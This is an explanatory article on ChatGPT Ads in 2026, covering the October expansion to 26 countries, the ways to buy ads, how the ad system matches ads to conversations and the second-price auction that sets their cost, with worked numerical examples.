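# ChatGPT Ads in October 2026: 26 more countries, new ad formats and automatic ad changes

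## What ChatGPT Ads is and what changed in October 2026

ChatGPT Ads is OpenAI's system for selling advertising inside its chatbot, ChatGPT. Businesses pay to show short, labelled ads, usually directly below an answer, to people who use ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest subscription. OpenAI began testing the ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and OpenAI was extending the system to 89 countries, according to its announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The same announcement puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week, which includes subscribers whose plans have no ads.

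OpenAI still calls ChatGPT Ads a beta. Its *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers warns that changes to the delivery systems can make an advertiser's spending fluctuate, and says the company has no benchmarks yet for good results.

### The ad as a user sees it

ChatGPT may show an ad below its answer to a user's question. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the US test, includes an example in which a user wants help planning a potluck. Below the planning tips is a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit from a shop named Heirloom Groceries, with the price and cooking time.

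OpenAI's introduction for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, lists six parts of the standard ad: the advertiser's name, its logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a landing page. The landing page is the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad, and its address is called the destination URL. OpenAI labels the ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer.

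Users see one ad unit at a time, though a unit may hold several images. A three-dot menu on the ad lets them hide it, report it, see why it was shown, or choose "Ask ChatGPT". That last option exists because ChatGPT has no access by default to the ads on a user's screen, according to OpenAI's user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. If someone types "is that kit any good?" under the enchilada ad, ChatGPT can't identify the kit unless they first share the ad through the menu. Users can also message an advertiser through an ad, and the advertiser sees those messages but nothing else from the chat.

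### Who sees ads and who does not

Ads run on two plans, Free and Go. Go is the low-cost subscription, which cost $8 a month in the United States when OpenAI introduced it there in January 2026. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have no ads.

People on the Free plan can also remove ads without paying by switching to an ads-free version in the settings. This version allows fewer messages and lacks some tools, such as image generation and deep research (ChatGPT's tool for longer research tasks). Go subscribers don't have this option. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in February that they did, but OpenAI's announcement of the same day offered it only on the Free plan, and that is still the case. A Go subscriber who wants no ads has to upgrade to Plus or Pro, or move to Free and switch to the ads-free version.

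OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It uses the age on the account and, where available, an age prediction based on how old the account is, when the person is usually active and the general topics they discuss. This safeguard requires an account. The February test covered only logged-in adults, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, the trade publication Digiday reported in *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI says people who are not logged in see only ads suitable for all ages.

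Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory of the user, have no ads on any plan. On every plan, OpenAI also bars ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. A health company may still advertise elsewhere in ChatGPT if it meets OpenAI's eligibility criteria, but OpenAI does not allow political advertising at all.

### The terms advertisers use

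An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, so an ad shown to the same person four times counts as four impressions. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants people to take after seeing the ad, such as making a purchase or signing up. OpenAI can report conversions only if the advertiser has set up a way to tell OpenAI about them.

OpenAI's *Measure Results* defines the ratios that advertisers track using these counts. Suppose OpenAI shows a bakery's ad 20,000 times, 100 people click, five of them order a cake, and the bakery pays $400. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions, is 0.5%. The average cost per click (CPC) is $4, and the average cost per thousand impressions (CPM, where M stands for *mille*) is $20. The bakery pays $80 per order. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it earns from each cake and how many of the five customers would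 have ordered without the ad.

Ads Manager is the OpenAI website where advertisers create, pay for and track their ads. Each campaign has a budget and a goal, and is divided into ad groups, which contain related ads and set the advertiser's maximum bid. Buying directly in Ads Manager is called self-serve. Advertisers can also buy through OpenAI's sales team, an advertising agency or a technology company that resells access. The self-serve option matters most to small businesses, which seldom have an agency.

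### What OpenAI has promised

On 16 January 2026, before it had shown any ads, OpenAI published five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Three of them are promises that users could hold the company to.

OpenAI makes a commitment to answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads will always be separate from answers and clearly labelled. The commitment still allows the conversation to influence which ads are shown, and OpenAI openly says that it does.

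Conversation privacy means that OpenAI keeps chats "private from advertisers" and never sells them its users' data. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks. The promise restricts what advertisers may see, but not what OpenAI's own ad system may use.

Under "choice and control," users can clear the data that OpenAI uses for ads and turn off ads personalization, the setting that lets ad selection draw on more than the current conversation. Turning it off changes which ads appear but does not remove them. OpenAI promised in January that there would always be some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them. The current help page also lists the free option to avoid ads, which has tighter limits.

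The two remaining principles describe the company's motives. Mission alignment ties advertising to OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Ads are supposed to serve that mission by making AI more accessible. Under long-term value, OpenAI says it does not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

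The help page now gives all five in shortened form. Its version of answer independence leaves out the sentence about optimizing answers for helpfulness, but the page links to the January text, which still includes that sentence.

### From the first announcement to September 2026

In its January post, OpenAI launched the Go plan in the United States and said it would soon test ads there on Free and Go. The test started on 9 February with a small group of advertisers who dealt directly with OpenAI and paid per thousand impressions.

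On 26 March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them, but it gave no figures for either claim. In the same update, it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the first outside the United States. By early May, advertisers could buy ads in all three countries, according to Digiday.

On May 5, OpenAI began rolling out a self-serve beta of Ads Manager and let advertisers pay per click as well as per thousand impressions (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). The beta opened ChatGPT ads to ordinary businesses, which had previously needed a direct arrangement with OpenAI or a partner such as the agency groups Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP. Advertisers who chose to pay per click owed nothing if nobody clicked their ad.

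Two days later OpenAI named the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as the next countries in the pilot. *ChatGPT ads go live in Japan and South Korea*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, dates the British launch to 6 June and the other two to later that month. Japan and South Korea were the first markets where most users do not write to ChatGPT in English, which matters because the system matches ads to conversations. OpenAI did not announce that ads had launched in all five countries until 11 August, so its announcements can come well after ads first appear.

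On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. It had added only eight countries abroad in the previous six months. At first, European advertisers had to buy ads through OpenAI's sales team or a partner. Self-serve buying opened in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa on 31 August. The same day, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ads business had reached a $1 billion annualized run rate.

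On 23 September, OpenAI began rolling out ads in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Taiwan. This brought the total to more than 60 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*.

### The October changes

On 5 October OpenAI announced a visual ad format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The ad shows several images from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates a picture for the user, and disappears once the picture is ready. Osmundson (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* that the test would run in the United States.

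The 26 additional countries followed on 21 October. Fourteen are in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru, and the rest are in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026).

OpenAI opened a beta of multi-image ads to advertisers in Ads Manager on 26 October, according to its help centre, *ChatGPT Ads*. Each ad has four to six square images from one advertiser, all linking to the same page.

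*ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (Southern, 2026) reported on 30 October that creative enhancements, the setting that lets OpenAI automatically alter an ad's text, language, image size and link, were now on unless an advertiser opted out. OpenAI mentioned the change in its weekly email to advertisers, which Schwartz (2026) published the same day in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*. OpenAI also wrote in the email that the standard ad card is getting wider on desktop computers and that existing ads will fill it without the advertiser doing anything.

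## Checking where ads run and who can buy them

### The 26 countries

Press reports on 21 October named 11 of the 26 countries OpenAI was adding. Besides the four Latin American ones already mentioned, The News International listed Nigeria, South Africa, Serbia, Ukraine, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

We can infer most of the rest from a later announcement. On 12 November Aleph, which sells digital advertising on behalf of online platforms, said it would sell ChatGPT ads in 44 markets. *Publicidad en ChatGPT llega a Costa Rica*, an article in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, lists all 44. Eighteen of them already had self-serve buying at the start of October, which leaves 26. Pakistan is not among those 26, so including it gives 27 candidates for the 26 new countries.

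| Region | Named in reports on 21 October | Inferred from Aleph's markets |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru | Bolivia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Paraguay, Puerto Rico, Uruguay |
| Europe and Central Asia | Serbia, Ukraine | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa | Nigeria, South Africa | Kenya |
| South and East Asia | Bangladesh, Cambodia, Pakistan | Hong Kong, Sri Lanka |

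The Latin American names are the most reliable, because there are 14 of them and OpenAI added 14 countries in the region. *Chat GPT tendrá anunción en Perú* (2026), a report by the Peruvian broadcaster Panamericana Televisión, gives a regional total of 16, which matches these 14 plus Mexico and Brazil. OpenAI might have counted Puerto Rico, a US territory, with the United States, but that would leave only 13 names.

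Outside Latin America, there are 13 candidates for 12 spots in the October group. The October reports confirm seven of them, so one of the other six (Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kenya, Hong Kong and Sri Lanka) was probably not in the group. Aleph may be selling to businesses in a place where ChatGPT shows no ads, or OpenAI may have added a country in the three weeks before Aleph's announcement.

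The News International includes the Middle East among the regions of the expansion, but none of the 27 places is there. The newspaper may only be using the business label "Europe, the Middle East and Africa" loosely. If OpenAI did add a Middle Eastern country, two of those six names are wrong, not one.

### Why the totals disagree

OpenAI's help page *Ads Manager Availability* listed 63 countries with self-serve buying on 1 October. The 26 new countries bring that to 89, which matches OpenAI's stated total.

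The figure to use for the new total is 89 countries, which is the 63 reported for September plus the 26 added. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the total as 83, up from 63, and attributed the figures to OpenAI, but that is an increase of only 20. The payments news site PYMNTS printed both 89 and 80 in the same article, according to AiSeek's summary of the coverage, *OpenAI adds 26 markets to ChatGPT advertising rollout* (2026). The 83 could be a misprint and the 80 a rounded figure, but neither has a published explanation.

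The total of 89 countries may be a count of those where businesses can buy ads for themselves. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, pointed out that when OpenAI announced in September that ChatGPT Ads had passed 60 countries, it linked that figure to the self-serve list. OpenAI uses the word "availability", which readers could easily take to mean that people in all 89 countries are already seeing ads.

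### Seeing, targeting and buying

"ChatGPT Ads is available in Peru" could mean that people in Peru see ads, that advertisers can target Peru, or that Peruvian companies can open self-serve accounts. These don't always start at the same time. British users saw ads before British advertisers could buy them directly, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total* (2026). In India, ads went live on 29 August and self-serve buying started on 31 August.

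**Do people in the country see ads?** OpenAI's launch announcements are the place to start, but they give only the date a rollout begins. In September OpenAI wrote that ads would "begin rolling out" in seven Asian markets that day, and Rijo notes that it published no local activation times. OpenAI also emails users about ads, and it emailed European users on 15 August, more than a week before ads were due there.

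Asking one friend in the country is a weak test of whether ads run there. A friend who sees no ads may have a paid plan without them, have switched to the ad-free version of the Free plan, or not have asked about anything an advertiser wants to sell. It is better to have several adults on the Free or Go plan try ordinary shopping questions. If any of them gets a sponsored listing, ads have started.

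**Can a campaign target the country?** Advertisers can limit a campaign to chosen places (geo-targeting). The availability page covers where the buyer is, not which places a campaign can target. Advertisers with an account should check the location options while drafting a campaign. Those buying through an agency or reseller should ask it to confirm that the campaign can target the country before they agree a budget.

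**Can the business open a self-serve account?** This is the question that the availability page answers. The steps are:

1. Identify the company that will advertise and receive the bills. OpenAI's rule applies to this legal entity, wherever its customers or marketing staff happen to be.
2. Find that company's country on the availability page. "Available" means that the company can buy directly in Ads Manager.
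3. If the country is missing or has the label "Coming Soon", sign up anyway. OpenAI will send a notification when self-serve opens there, but its FAQ warns that an account gives no access before then.
4. If the country is available, have one person create the account and invite colleagues afterwards. OpenAI's *Ads Manager Beta account setup* lets that person sign in with an existing ChatGPT login. They can enter the company's website address, which Ads Manager uses to help create a first ad, or go straight to Ads Manager.

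The legal-entity rule can help companies with offices in several countries. Rijo gives the example of a regional hub registered in Singapore, which can buy ads directly because Singapore is on the list. A company registered in an unlisted country cannot buy directly, even if its customers are in a listed one.

The page changes quickly, so it is worth checking on the day. On 2 September it listed 52 countries. By 24 September it listed 63, and OpenAI had added the legal-entity rule. Seven of the 11 new countries were the Asian markets that OpenAI announced on 23 September, and the others were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

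The country table is more reliable than the introduction above it. On 1 October, a month after self-serve opened in Europe, the introduction still directed advertisers in "the new European markets" to OpenAI's sales team and partners, but the table marked all the European countries in it as available.

### The four ways to buy

OpenAI sells ads through its own sales team, advertising agencies, technology partners and a self-serve option. The sales team, called Ads Solutions, is for larger advertisers with complex needs, who can contact it through a form on the availability page. The agency partners are big international groups, and by September they included Havas Media. A technology partner may handle billing and support as well as access.

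Self-serve was the last of the four routes to open in Europe, but in Southeast Asia and Taiwan OpenAI opened all four on the first day.

Businesses in the 26 new markets could buy ads through self-serve at launch, according to news reports, but the reports differ on the other way to buy. A Reuters story, published in The Express Tribune as *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan and 25 more countries* (2026), lists technology partners, while The News International lists "authorized agency partners". Neither mentions OpenAI's sales team. A business in a new market could therefore expect to find some kind of partner, and had good reason to try self-serve first.

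Under its agreement, Aleph provides the partner route in most of the new countries. Brands and agencies sign a contract with Aleph, which invoices them locally, helps them get started and is their first contact when something goes wrong. Aleph's founder, Gastón Taratuta, said in a statement quoted by La Nación that advertisers would receive bills in their own currency and could get credit. El Financiero's *ChatGPT anuncia novedad que impactará a empresas y usuarios de Costa Rica* adds that Aleph has its own payment system. These payment options could matter more than any Ads Manager feature to a small business without an international credit card.

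La Nación calls the alliance exclusive, which probably means that Aleph is the only company with this reseller role in its 44 markets. Businesses there probably haven't lost self-serve, since 18 of the 44 markets were already on OpenAI's self-serve list before the deal and, according to the October reports, the new countries were due to get it too. But the newspaper doesn't say what the exclusivity covers, so an advertiser that already works with another reseller would need to ask whether that arrangement can continue.

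### Additions and delays since October

The local reports from November and early December cover places already in the table above, and none describes a postponed launch. Aleph's list has one name too many, so it may include a late addition.

The dates in these reports are hard to interpret. On 27 November, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, *Prompts, anuncios e inversión* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in the Uruguayan newspaper El País that ads had reached Uruguay and that several brands were trying them. La Nación reported on 3 December that ads were available in Costa Rica. Its article says that businesses could buy them through Aleph from November, but a photo caption gives 2 December as the start date.

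This makes 21 October a poor guide to when businesses in a particular country began to advertise, or when users there first saw the ads. It doesn't establish that OpenAI was late, though. Aleph announced its deal on 12 November, and a newspaper may well treat the arrival of a local seller as the arrival of the ads.

### An example: selling from Peru to Chile

Suppose a shoe retailer registered in Peru delivers to Chile and wants to advertise there. OpenAI added both countries in October.

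The retailer first needs to know whether Chileans see ads. Chile is one of the 11 countries that reports named on the day, and the rollout began in October, so it should be well under way by December. The retailer could confirm this by asking a few Chilean customers on the Free plan whether they see ads.

The retailer looks up Peru on the availability page to find out whether it can open an account. Chile's status doesn't affect this, because the company that will advertise and pay is Peruvian. If Peru is available, the retailer signs up, drafts a campaign and looks for Chile among the location options. It should do this before spending money on new photographs or a Chilean version of its website, because having an account in Peru doesn't guarantee that it can target Chile.

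If the page shows Chile as available but not Peru, the retailer can't qualify by giving a Chilean delivery address. It would need a Chilean company, such as a subsidiary, to be the advertiser and pay the bills. It would be simpler to contact Aleph's team for Peru, who can sign the contract and send the invoice locally. Aleph also covers Chile, but the newspaper reports describe businesses buying in their own markets and don't mention campaigns aimed abroad. The retailer should ask whether those are possible before signing.

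A retailer in Pakistan that wanted to reach people in Bangladesh would make the same checks, looking up Pakistan for the account and Bangladesh for the campaign. If self-serve didn't work, it could not use Aleph's local service, because Pakistan is not one of the 44 markets. It would have to try another technology partner, an agency that buys ChatGPT ads, or OpenAI's sales team.

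## How an ad is matched to a conversation, priced and placed

Suppose the Peruvian shoe retailer gets its account, finds Chile among the location options and starts a campaign for waterproof walking boots. A woman in Santiago who uses the Free plan asks ChatGPT what to pack for five days of hiking in Patagonia. She then adds that her old boots leak, she has wide feet and she wants to spend less than $100. The retailer wants its ad to appear under ChatGPT's next reply, but it can't buy that conversation or reserve a word in it. OpenAI's system determines whether the ad suits the conversation, whether it beats the competing ads and how much a click will cost.

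OpenAI described that system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, published on its *Engineering* page on 21 October, the day of the expansion. An ad stack is the set of programs that select, price and deliver ads. EconoTimes summarised the steps the next day in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

### From the conversation to a list of candidates

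The ad system starts by turning the context of the conversation into search queries. For the woman in Santiago, one might be "wide waterproof hiking boots under $100", although she never typed that phrase. Advertisers can't see these queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report results by prompt, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. People who buy search ads are used to reading the searches that triggered their ads and blocking the useless ones, but the shoe retailer can't do that here. If half its clicks come from people who want rubber boots for the garden, it will have to work that out from what they do on its website.

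The system also turns the context into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the conversation is (0.8, 0.6), the boot ad is (0.6, 0.8) and an ad for an enchilada kit is (−0.6, 0.8). A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. The boot ad scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and the enchilada kit scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Because embeddings represent meaning, the boot ad would score well even if it used none of the woman's words.

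Finding the stored embeddings closest to a given one is called nearest-neighbour search. The simplest method compares the conversation with every ad, which can be too slow when there are many ads and the reply is due in seconds. OpenAI instead uses approximate indexes, which organise the embeddings in advance so that each search covers only the part of the collection most likely to contain close matches. This is faster, but it sometimes misses the closest ad.

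Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this task interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. EconoTimes describes this as a separate step from the search. OpenAI probably wants both because "My boots leak, what should I buy?" and "My boots leak, how do I seal them?" would have similar embeddings, but only the first person is shopping for boots. A model that reads the whole exchange is more likely to tell them apart.

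*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model as the "orchestrator" of the whole process, including the auctions. According to EconoTimes, a separate auction tool picks the winner and sets the price. The two accounts are consistent if the model calls the auction tool and supplies its inputs but leaves the calculation to the tool.

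### Checks before and after the auction

Candidate ads go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. OpenAI has not published the exact tests, but presumably eligibility is whether the ad may run in this setting, relevance is how well it fits the conversation, and engagement is how likely the user is to respond to it.

Other filters apply each campaign's rules. In the Santiago conversation, they might remove one rival's boot ad because its campaign covers only Argentina, and another's because its campaign has spent its daily budget. If the retailer has two nearly identical ads among the candidates, the filter for duplicates should leave one.

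In a last check, the system may suppress an ad that has won the auction if the ad is classified as inappropriate or arrives too late to display. OpenAI runs its advertising services separately from the system that writes the answers, so a slow ad system doesn't delay the reply, but the advertiser loses the placement. OpenAI also cites this separation as part of its argument that ads don't influence the answers. When an ad does appear, another model, not the advertiser, writes a neutral introduction for it.

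Most questions get no ad. In August, Rijo (2026) reported in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* that Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising, had found ads on 4.47% of US queries, with one item per answer. The retail figures in that title suggest that coverage is uneven. If the percentages all describe the same set of queries, ads appeared on about 7.3% of retail queries (4.47% × 39 ÷ 24) and about 3.6% of the rest. That would put the boot retailer in one of the busier parts of the market, though more than nine in ten retail queries would still have had no ad.

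The matching also makes mistakes. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that the system found places for ads and produced clicks at a reasonable rate, but that problems began after the click. This would be expected if people click out of curiosity on ads that don't match what they need. It also suggests that click-through rate is a poor way to judge a campaign. The report came out two months before OpenAI described its ad stack, so the matching may have improved since.

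### What the advertiser controls

Advertisers can influence the matching mainly through context hints, which describe the conversations in which an ad may be relevant. They write these hints for each ad group and can name topics, needs or keywords, but OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* warns that hints "guide matching but are not exact-match targeting rules". The retailer can't ensure that its ad appears whenever someone mentions Patagonia, and the ad may also appear in conversations that none of its hints describes.

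OpenAI recommends writing hints as descriptive phrases rather than single words, and including information the ad leaves out. For an ad that already shows boots, "people preparing for a multi-day hike in wet weather who need a wide fit" is a better hint than "boots" because it describes a situation and a kind of customer. OpenAI also advises against combining unrelated products in one ad group. If the retailer sells school shoes too, they should go in a separate group with their own hints, so that the system doesn't have to match one description to two very different sorts of conversation.

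The ad's wording also matters. OpenAI says in *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) that clear, specific copy about a product's benefits is more likely to be relevant to users, meaning copy that explains the product's practical value, who it is for and when it helps. "Waterproof boots in wide fittings, delivered across Chile" gives the system and the reader more information than "Step into adventure".

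Advertisers can also limit a campaign by location or audience, and since August they have been able to exclude the iPhone app, the Android app or the web, as Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads gains 3-platform targeting as reporting stays at 2 buckets*. Someone who uses ChatGPT in a phone's browser counts as "web" for these exclusions but as "mobile" in the reports, so a retailer whose checkout works badly on phones could exclude both apps and still see mobile visitors in its figures.

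Personal data can also affect which ad is selected, if the user's settings allow it. When the system launched in Europe, OpenAI left personalised targeting off in the European Economic Area, so advertisers there had to rely more on the conversation.

The advertiser sets a maximum bid and a daily budget, which limits how many auctions it can afford to win. At $2.50 a click, $50 a day buys 20 clicks. The system also spreads spending over the day, which is called pacing, so it may hold an ad back from a well-suited conversation to save money for later. Adjusting the budget hour by hour is unwise because spending figures can be seven or eight hours late. OpenAI warns that an advertiser may owe money even when the displayed spend is zero.

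### Paying for impressions, clicks or likely customers

OpenAI offers three ways to pay. They differ mainly in who loses money when an ad doesn't work.

| Method | What the advertiser pays for | What can go wrong for the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| CPM | Every thousand impressions | Few people click |
| CPC | Each click | People click but don't buy |
| oCPC | Each click, with the system seeking clicks likely to convert | The system has too little conversion data to predict well |

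The bakery from the first section paid $400 and got 100 clicks. If only 50 people had clicked, it would still owe $400 if it paid by impression, or $8 per click. If it paid $4 per click, it would owe $200, and OpenAI would earn $200 less. Charging per click therefore gives OpenAI a reason to show the ads people are most likely to click.

With optimised cost per click (oCPC), the advertiser still pays for clicks, but the system aims for more valuable clicks. Suppose an order is worth $60 to the shoe retailer. A click from someone with a 5% chance of ordering is worth $3, and a click from someone with a 1% chance is worth 60 cents. A system that can tell these people apart should bid more for the first. This requires data on which earlier clicks led to orders, so oCPC suits a business that already reports its conversions to OpenAI and has a fair number of them. When OpenAI introduced per-click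 buying in May, it said it wanted systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone".

In January, before the first ads ran, the price was $60 per thousand impressions, according to *Eric Seufert* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with the advertising analyst. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reports that OpenAI had cut its prices sharply by October.

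The most recent figure for the price of a click is $1.72, which Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. It comes from a single advertiser's account, so it is not a market rate. At the bakery's click-through rate of 0.5%, a thousand impressions bring five clicks, which would cost $8.60 at that price. The launch price of $60 per thousand impressions would have been as cheap per click only if about 3.5% of impressions had led to a click.

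Even a cheaper click can cost a shop more than it brings in. Rijo's article puts the revenue from an average visit at $0.89 for ChatGPT ads and $2.45 for Google search ads. At that rate, a shop paying $1.72 per click would take in about 52 cents for every dollar it spent, before the cost of the goods. To match the return on Google's ads, it could pay only about $0.26 per click. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* describes an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar of advertising over 28 days. However, that is a single success chosen by the company selling the ads, and the 52-cent estimate compares one account's click price with an average across shops. The boot retailer would do better to work out its own limit. If 2% of its visitors order and it earns $40 on each order before advertising, it can pay up to 80 cents per click without losing money.

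### How the auction sets the price

A bid is the most an advertiser will pay. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up, which is usually less than its bid. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses a second-price auction in its test of placements that hold several advertisers. It has not published its full formula for ranking ads, so the example here is illustrative.

Advertiser A is a large outdoor chain that bids $5 per click. Advertiser B is the shoe retailer, which bids $3. The system predicts that the woman in Santiago has a 1% chance of clicking A's ad and a 2% chance of clicking B's, because B's ad mentions wide fittings. Multiplying each bid by the chance of a click gives the value of showing the ad once:

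- A: $5 × 1% = 5 cents per impression
- B: $3 × 2% = 6 cents per impression

B wins with the lower bid. B needs to be worth 5 cents per impression to match A, and 5 cents divided by B's 2% click chance is $2.50, so B pays $2.50 if she clicks. In general, the winner's price per click is the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's click chance, divided by the winner's click chance.

Because of this division, a more appealing ad costs less per click. If B improves its ad and the predicted chance of a click rises to 2.5%, its price falls to $2. If the chance drops to 1.5%, B's ad is worth 4.5 cents per impression, and A wins and pays $4.50. The prediction matters as much as the bid, and an advertiser sees only its own side of the auction. A retailer that keeps losing auctions might do better to rewrite its ad than to raise its bid.

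The same calculation lets advertisers who pay in different ways compete. A third company bidding $55 per thousand impressions, or 5.5 cents each, would replace A as the runner-up and raise B's price to $2.75.

Economists call an auction truthful when bidders do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. This auction is truthful under some conditions. Suppose a click is worth $3 to B. If B bid $2.80, it would still win and pay $2.50, so it would save nothing. If it bid $2.40, it would lose a click it could have bought at a profit. A would have to bid more than $6 to win, and would then pay $6 for a click worth $5. If the winner paid its own bid instead, B would have good reason to bid $2.51 and to try to guess A's bid.

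The conditions are that the auction sells a single space, click predictions don't depend on bids, and no advertiser's budget runs out. But budgets do run out, so a business with $50 a day may prefer to bid low and collect more clicks at quiet times. Predictions can also depend on past bids if the system learns from earlier impressions. A new advertiser might then spend a week bidding more than a click is worth to it to build up a record of clicks.

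If only one suitable ad is left, there is no runner-up to set the price, so it depends on whatever minimum the seller has set, and OpenAI hasn't published one. That could matter in the countries it added in October, where few businesses may be bidding at first. OpenAI is also bringing in more bidders through Magnite and PubMatic, two companies whose software places ads across many websites. It signed deals with them in November, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use that software to upload ads and set bids and budgets, but OpenAI's own system keeps control. More bidders should mean fewer empty ad spaces, but also higher runner-up bids and therefore higher prices for other advertisers.

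### Several advertisers in one placement

In February, OpenAI told users that if several advertisers fitted a conversation, it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. The statement, quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), doesn't mention bids. In the October description, the auction determines the final placement. Relevance still matters because an irrelevant ad should fail the earlier checks and attract fewer clicks, but among ads that pass, a higher bid can place a slightly less relevant ad first.

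The second-price rule becomes harder to bid under when several advertisers share a placement. OpenAI hasn't explained how it applies the rule to each position. Search engines usually charge each advertiser just enough to beat the one below it. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007) showed in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that, under this method, bidding what a click is actually worth to you isn't always the best strategy.

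For example, two ad positions are for sale, and the first brings 100 clicks a day and the second 90. A click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to a third, and their ads are equally appealing. If they all bid what a click is worth to them, the first advertiser gets the top position, pays $4 a click and makes a profit of $6 × 100 = $600 a day. If it bids $3 instead, it gets the second position and pays $2 a click, and its profit rises to $8 × 90 = $720 a day.

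For the shoe retailer, bidding what a click is worth is sound when one ad appears alone, but only a starting point when several appear together. If OpenAI extends the test, advertisers will need results for each position to see how many clicks the lower ones get.

### How researchers have designed chatbot auctions

OpenAI auctions ad space below an answer that a separate system writes. Academic researchers have often studied a harder problem, in which the ad is part of the answer.

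*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) sets out a general framework for this. One module modifies the chatbot's answer to include an ad, another handles the bids, a third predicts how users will respond, and an auction determines what to show. The seller has to weigh revenue against users' satisfaction, because an ad that earns more may make the answer worse. Bidding is also harder, because the shoe retailer knows roughly what a click on its own ad is worth but would have to value a paragraph about boots that a model had just written. An auction would be truthful only if advertisers knew that value and their bids couldn't influence the predictions.

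*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie, Rezaei and Shin, 2024) proposes dividing the answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and holding an auction for each. Each auction picks its winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the ads' bids and relevance. If we measure relevance by the click chances in the example above and make the probabilities proportional to the scores of 5 and 6 cents, A would appear about 45% of the time and B about 55%. An auction that always picks the higher score would show B every time.

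The lottery gives up some value in each auction to spread the space among more advertisers. It maximises logarithmic social welfare, which balances total value against fairness between bidders. Its payment rule makes truthful bidding the best policy, but this result assumes that advertisers can't change their relevance scores. If an advertiser could raise its score by stuffing its ad with popular phrases, it could gain an advantage without changing its bid.

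OpenAI avoids much of this difficulty by keeping ads out of the answer, so it doesn't have to price changes to a paragraph, and advertisers can bid for something familiar. But outsiders can't check what its ad system rewards, as they can with the rules published in full in the research papers, because a single unpublished weight for relevance or the risk of annoying users could change which advertiser wins.

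### Keeping ads out of sensitive conversations

If the woman in Santiago mentions that she needs ankle support because she is recovering from a fracture, the conversation now includes personal health, one of the topics OpenAI doesn't allow ads near. The system has to detect the change and show no ad, even though she is still shopping for boots and the retailer still wants to reach her.

In January, OpenAI said it would keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics". By October, it was also trying to keep them away from people in emotionally vulnerable situations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Such situations are harder to detect than topics, because someone who asks for a restaurant for twelve people may be planning a birthday or a funeral lunch, and the clue may be several messages back.

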